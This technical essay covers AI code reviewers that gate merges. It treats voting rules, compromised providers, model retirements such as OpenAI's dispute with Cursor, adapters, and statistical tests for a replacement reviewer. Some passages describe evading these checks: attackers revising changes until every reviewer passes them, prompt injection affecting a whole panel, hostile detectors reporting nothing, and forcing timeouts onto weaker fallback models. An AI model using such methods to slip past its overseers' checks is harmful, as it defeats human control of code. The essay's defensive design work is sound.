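| Rule | Harmful changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass with one reviewer compromised | Harmless changes blocked |
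|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 1% | 14.3% |

The unanimous rule is much safer than the majority rule, but it blocks many more harmless changes because any one reviewer can block a change. At 10,000 pull requests a week, nearly all of them harmless, it would block about 1,430, compared with about 70 under the majority rule. A single hostile reviewer could also stop all work by objecting to everything, whereas under the majority rule this would raise the share of harmless changes blocked to about 10%.

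False alarms can grow quickly when any reading can block a change. When Dong pooled 20 readings by models from three families, they caught 48.2% of the defective programs but blocked 36.0% of the correct ones, more than twice the share that the OpenAI auditor blocked. Few teams would tolerate a gate with that many false alarms.

Correlated errors weaken the unanimous rule more than the majority rule. One simple way to model Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 is to assume that the three reviewers act as one on 39% of changes and independently on the rest. The unanimous rule then passes 4.0% of harmful changes instead of 0.1%, and the majority rule passes 5.6% instead of 2.8%. A unanimous rule with only two reviewers would pass 4.5%, so the third reviewer adds little.

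With the same correlation but one reviewer compromised, the unanimous rule still has a clear advantage, passing 4.5% of harmful changes compared with 15.5% under the majority rule. If reviewers share many errors, the possibility of compromise is therefore the better reason to require unanimity. A company could limit the drawbacks by requiring unanimity only for sensitive files and letting a second person overrule an objection.

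These rates describe typical harmful changes, but an attacker who can buy access to the same three models can privately revise and test a change until all of them pass it. Prompt injection can also affect the whole panel, because every reviewer reads the same pull request. The person's approval, H, should therefore remain a separate condition of the merge rule, however many models vote.

Using different providers helps most when the attacker controls a provider. If a company's three reviewers all use the same provider, an intruder there can choose all three verdicts, and no voting rule helps. If each uses a different provider, the intruder controls only one verdict, even if the models make many of the same mistakes. The company loses this protection if it sends all the requests through one model gateway, because an attacker who takes over the gateway can change every verdict. It should connect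 to each provider separately and give each reviewer its own credentials.

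## Replacing a reviewer's provider safely

A company can lose any provider it depends on. An intruder may break into the provider's systems, or the provider may change a model's behavior, retire the model, suffer an outage or stop serving the company.

These losses differ in how much warning the company gets and whether it can still trust the verdicts it already has. After a breach, the company has to cut the reviewer off at once and treat past verdicts as suspect. When a provider retires a model, the old verdicts remain as reliable as before, and the company usually has weeks or months to prepare. An outage comes without warning but normally ends by itself. A change to the model is the hardest to notice because answers keep arriving in the usual form.

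### Losing access to Cursor's models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5

Cursor makes a code editor whose AI features can run on models from several providers. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, partly to get a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was then supplying models to a rival's product.

On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and that these 76 days were the longest notice it provided for. OpenAI said it was cancelling because it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and said Cursor would get none of its future models.

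A team whose reviewer ran on an OpenAI model inside Cursor stood to lose more from OpenAI's departure than a developer who used the same model in chat. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that customers could enter their own OpenAI key for chat and agent requests, but that the key wouldn't work with background agents, automations, or Cursor's command-line tool and programming interface. A reviewer that starts whenever someone opens a pull request would probably depend on one of these. The team could have switched to another model in Cursor, but it would then have relied on verdicts from a model it hadn't tested as a reviewer.

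The cutoff didn't happen. On 12 November, the day it was due, OpenAI extended access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds newer ones. SpaceX had by then renamed the product Grok Build. Customers had no say in the dispute and had to plan for a date that changed at the last moment. Clubic points out that the new safeguards are still largely undisclosed, so customers can't judge how likely another dispute is.

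OpenAI announced that from 14 October GPT-5.5 would no longer be available in Codex to people who sign in through a ChatGPT plan, but would remain available through the API (Business Today, *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*). A reviewer set to use GPT-5.5 through a plan would have lost its model that day. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends a sample review workflow that names the same model but uses an API key, so that workflow would have kept working.

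Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had planned the same change for GPT-5.4, with one month's notice. It told customers to look for the old name in workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. A company could easily overlook a reviewer in one of these places. In *The Codex Model Sunset*, Vaughan (2026) considers unattended jobs with a fixed model name the most exposed. Automatic reviewers are usually jobs of this kind.

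API customers lose models too, though they generally get more notice. OpenAI announced in June that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 would leave its API on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that from that day, requests naming these models will return an error and fine-tuned versions will stop working. A company that had trained a GPT-5 reviewer on its own past pull requests would lose that training. Changing the model's name may not be enough to restore the reviewer, because the recommended replacements reject some settings that GPT-5 accepted. Input to the replacement for GPT-5 mini also costs four times as much.

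Some customers get much less than six months' notice. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* lists minimum notice periods of three months for certain specialised models and as little as two weeks for previews, and adds that safety or compliance concerns can shorten them. A company should therefore know how long it needs to replace a reviewer that makes gating decisions, and avoid models that could be shut down with less notice than that.

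### A verdict that any provider can supply

Replacement is easier if the gate never reads a provider's reply directly. A small program, often called an adapter, can translate each reply into a form with fixed fields that the company has defined. When the company changes provider, it rewrites the adapter and leaves the gate alone. For pull request 412, the date correction from the earlier example, the form might look like this:

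| Field | Example | Why the gate or the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Object | The gate accepts only "approve" or "object" and treats anything else as no answer |
| Code version | The digital fingerprint of the latest commit | A verdict on one version can't count for another |
| Evidence | A file, a line number and the rule that the change breaks | A person or a program can check the claim |
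| Reviewer | The provider, the dated model version and the version of the instructions | The company can later find every verdict that a faulty reviewer gave |
| Time taken | Four minutes | The gate treats an answer after the deadline as no answer |

The adapter should fill in the last two fields itself, because a model can be wrong about its own version. The company also has to decide in advance how to handle a missing answer. If a gate receives no answer, it should normally stop the action.

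ai-slop-gate's *Canonical Architecture* documents a working version of this arrangement. The tool checks code with ordinary scanners and with language models from several providers. Every scanner and model returns the same kind of record, which includes the provider's name, the model's name and a list of observations. A single policy engine turns the observations into one of three decisions, "allow", "advisory" or "blocking", and only "blocking" makes the check fail. The documentation explicitly rules out policy logic written for a particular provider. The tool also stores models' replies to save money, but it files them under the model's name, so a new model can't inherit its predecessor's verdicts.

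A gate can still depend on a particular model even if its rules don't mention that model. Each observation in ai-slop-gate carries a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose a company blocks every change with a security finding scored above 0.8. Another model may give the same finding 0.7, and the unchanged rule would let the change through. Dong's auditors similarly differed in how serious a problem had to be before they blocked a program. The company should therefore keep such thresholds in the adapter and reset them for each new model.

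A company also cannot count on providers to keep a common format for requests. According to OpenAI's *Codex Models*, Codex can use other providers' models if they support either of two OpenAI formats, but OpenAI will remove support for one of those formats in future releases.

### Exchanging detectors behind an unchanged gate

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, built and tested a gate of this kind for a related purpose, stopping a language model from releasing harmful answers. Their design borrows from Linux, where fixed points in the operating system's core call replaceable security modules before allowing an action.

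The system's detectors read a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each word. One kind, a *probe*, is a small classifier trained to recognise a harmful topic. Another, a *transcoder*, breaks the activations into many separate features that a rule can refer to. Each detector outputs only named numbers, which rules compare with thresholds. A release gate, which contains no detector code or thresholds, holds the answer back until the required checks have run.

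Zhang and colleagues replaced the probes with a transcoder on the same model, Qwen3-4B, without changing the gate. A third detector, for Google's Gemma-3-4B, had to read the activations at a new point, but the gate again stayed the same.

The gate distinguishes three outcomes for every request: the checks ran, the answer ended before the checks were due, or the checks failed. A failed check never counts as permission. To test this, the researchers removed evidence from 416 requests, and the gate returned a fixed refusal every time. The operator must state beforehand whether to release answers that end early. A company could treat its AI reviewer the same way, with separate rules for a pull request that needs no review and one whose review crashed.

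The rules in this system can refuse an answer or cut it short but never grant permission, so adding a detector can only make the gate stricter. Replacing a detector means removing the old one, which can weaken the gate, so the company still has to test what the replacement catches.

Zhang and colleagues treat this question separately from whether the gate works properly. On a standard set of harmful requests, one probe-based policy cut the rate of successful attacks from 39.4% to 3.3%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. These figures apply only to that policy and its thresholds, and a transcoder behind the same gate would have its own. The system assumes that nobody has compromised the detectors, and it relies on each detector to handle attackers who adapt to it. A hostile detector could report nothing, and nothing in its output would trigger the gate. The experiment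 therefore supports the interface but provides little evidence about whether a provider behind it is safe to trust.

### A model other than the one named

A recorded model version can become incorrect without any edit to the company's settings, because some model names refer to whatever version is current. Some cloud services also move customers to a newer model automatically when they retire an old one. This avoids an outage but leaves the gate relying on an untested reviewer. If the gate fails closed, an error is safer, because somebody then has to choose the replacement. Where the provider offers dated versions, the company should specify one.

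The provider may also serve something different from the model it names. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, comparing their answers with those from Meta's published weights. Answers from 11 of the services followed a measurably different pattern. A provider may compress a model to save money, so a difference needn't mean fraud, but a compressed reviewer may miss things that the original caught.

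Researchers could make this comparison because anyone can download Llama's weights and run them. A company using a closed model can compare only against the model's earlier answers, but it can still detect a change by sending the same known cases every week and counting the verdicts. If the reviewer caught 97 of 100 harmful cases last month and catches 85 now, the company should withdraw the reviewer's authority, whatever the version field contains.

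### From revoked keys to an interim rule

Suppose the company learns that an intruder has had access to its provider's systems. It first revokes the reviewer's repository token and its key to the provider's service, then dismisses the reviewer's approvals on all open pull requests. It uses the recorded versions and dates to list the merged changes to recheck.

An expiry date limits the damage if the company forgets to revoke a key. Since September 2026, OpenAI (2026) has let customers set an expiry date when they create a project key, and administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime for new keys. An expiry date does not replace revocation. If the model is merely being retired, the company should revoke the old reviewer's access last, so that the old and new reviewers can run side by side.

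The company then needs an interim rule. The safe choice is to treat the reviewer's approval, R, as false in the existing rule:

D and H and (R or S) becomes D and H and S

D and (H or R) becomes D and H

The first rule now requires two people for every change. The second requires one person where the reviewer's approval used to be enough. If the reviewer had been the only approver for 6,000 of the company's 10,000 weekly pull requests, people would now have to read those 6,000. At ten minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time staff. Few companies have that many people to spare, so a manager may be tempted to set R to true until the new reviewer arrives. It is better to decide in advance which changes can wait.

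### How many known cases a new reviewer needs

While the interim rule is in force, the company can replay cases whose correct verdict it knows. These should include harmful changes, harmless changes that look suspicious, and every attack that misled the old reviewer.

The number of harmful cases determines how strong a claim the test can support. If a reviewer's true miss rate is p, and the cases are independent, it catches all of n cases with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all 59 out of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. A clean run of 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, because a worse reviewer would produce that result less than one time in twenty. The same reasoning requires 299 cases for a miss rate below 1%. If the reviewer misses a case or two, the company needs more:

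| Misses in the test | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company should choose the number of cases before the test. Even a good reviewer, with a true miss rate of 1%, has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss, so a company that wants to recognise good reviewers needs a larger test that tolerates a few errors. A reviewer that misses 13% of harmful changes would almost never pass. Several published miss rates for reviewers are above 5%, so some companies may have to accept a weaker standard, such as matching the old reviewer, and give the new one less authority.

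Two common shortcuts make the results meaningless. One is testing 59 variations on five attacks, which is closer to testing five cases than 59. The other is adjusting the reviewer's instructions after each failure and testing again. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-case test on a single try, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten tries with fresh cases. If the company reuses the same cases, the new instructions may work only on those cases, so it should keep a separate set for the final test.

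Tests on harmless changes need the same care. A run of 299 harmless changes without a false alarm supports a false-alarm rate below 1%, but at 10,000 pull requests a week, that could still mean almost 100 false alarms a week.

### Running the new reviewer without authority

The company can measure false alarms better by letting the new reviewer judge real pull requests while the gate ignores its verdicts. Two weeks of this would produce 20,000 verdicts. The company should hide the verdicts from the people who approve changes, so that their decisions remain independent. The trial also shows how often the reviewer misses its deadline and whether the adapter can read every reply.

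The trial gives almost no information about misses. If one pull request in 5,000 is malicious, the trial would contain about four, and the company might not know which four. The company therefore needs both the known cases and the trial, because they measure different things.

The company should compare the reviewers on individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old and new reviewers each miss 15 of 300 harmful cases. If they miss the same 15, switching makes little difference. If the old reviewer caught 12 of the cases the new one misses, attacks that used to fail would now succeed, even though the miss rate is still 5%. The company may be able to cover those 12 with a fixed rule before switching.

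The company can then grant authority in stages. The new reviewer might comment for a week, then hold a veto that a second person can override, and later supply one of two required approvals. If the company previously let the reviewer's approval suffice on its own, it should restore that power last, and only for files where a wrong approval would do little harm. At each stage, it should keep the interim rule as a setting it can turn back on.

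### What random cases leave out

A miss rate below 1% applies only to cases like those in the test. A reviewer that catches all 299 may still have a weakness that none of them tests, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it every time.

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode succeeded against a model on which Trajectory Labs had recorded no successful attacks. A larger random sample would have made the estimate for ordinary attacks more precise, but it would have been no more likely to include Rehberger's.

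The company should also give skilled testers a fixed amount of time to break the new reviewer, with access to its instructions and permission to keep adjusting their attacks. If they find nothing in two weeks, the company has learned that those testers need more than two weeks to find a working attack. That result is useful but can't be converted into a percentage, so the company still has to write its merge rule on the assumption that someone will find a working attack.

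### The price of a spare

A company that wants to change providers quickly may route its requests through a model gateway, which can switch providers with one setting. But the gateway then holds a key for every provider, reads all the code and passes on every verdict, so an attacker who takes it over gets more than they would from breaking into any one provider. The gateway becomes part of the trusted computing base, and replacing the provider behind it doesn't help if the gateway itself has failed. The company should be able to revoke the gateway's keys separately and reach at least one provider without it.

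A second provider also means another company sees the code. If each of three providers had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 3%. The code's owner can reduce this exposure by testing the spare provider on old or public code and sending it private code only when the spare is needed, but will then learn less about how the spare handles the private code.

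A company could instead keep a downloadable model on its own servers, where no provider can withdraw it and no code is sent outside. The company would have to pay for the hardware and might get a weaker reviewer. ai-slop-gate supports both local and rented models, but according to its documentation the local option can't analyse a GitHub pull request directly, so a spare that fits the same interface may still lack a function the company depends on.

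Many gateways can move to another model automatically when the first doesn't respond. Suppose the main reviewer misses 5% of harmful changes and the last model in the chain misses 30%. If the last model handles 2% of requests, the average miss rate is only 5.5%, which looks acceptable. An attacker who can choose when to submit, or who can make the main reviewer time out with an enormous change, faces the 30% instead:

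miss rate the attacker can choose = max(m₁, m₂, …)

where each m is the miss rate of one model in the chain. Automatic fallback is reasonable for comments. At a gate, the company should allow it only to a reviewer that has passed the same tests, and otherwise treat the main reviewer's failure as no answer. Shared errors don't matter much for this purpose, because the spare replaces the main reviewer and doesn't have to catch what it misses.

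### Advisory reviewers are easier to replace

All this work is necessary because the reviewer has authority over merges. If a company's reviewer only comments, the company can turn it off in an afternoon, and the merge rule is still D and H. It can try a new model the next day and drop it if the comments are poor.

*Deterministic First, LLM Second* describes how Longshore replaced an AI reviewer in a repository of add-ons for Claude Code. The old reviewer, built on Google's Gemini, could veto submissions. It kept failing because of usage limits, timeouts and malformed replies, but so much of the workflow depended on it that Longshore expected removing it to take weeks. In May 2026, he moved the decision to 12 fixed rules and had another model write a five-line summary of each submission that passed. The model gets one attempt and five seconds. If it fails, the verdict appears without a summary.

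Longshore then deleted the old reviewer within about a day, after a single trial run of its replacement. He says he could move that quickly because the model had no part in the decision. That is convincing for the summary, which he could replace at any time without affecting a verdict, but less so for the 12 rules, which had taken over the gating decision. The first real submission exposed two faults in the surrounding code, one of which prevented the comment from appearing. Ordinary code also needs a trial before it makes gating decisions. These rules check a submission's form and completeness, so they can't replace a model's opinion of what the code does.

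People may come to depend on a reviewer's comments even when no rule requires them. When a company switches off an advisory reviewer, it should tell the staff who approve changes, because anyone used to seeing its objections may take their absence as a clean review.
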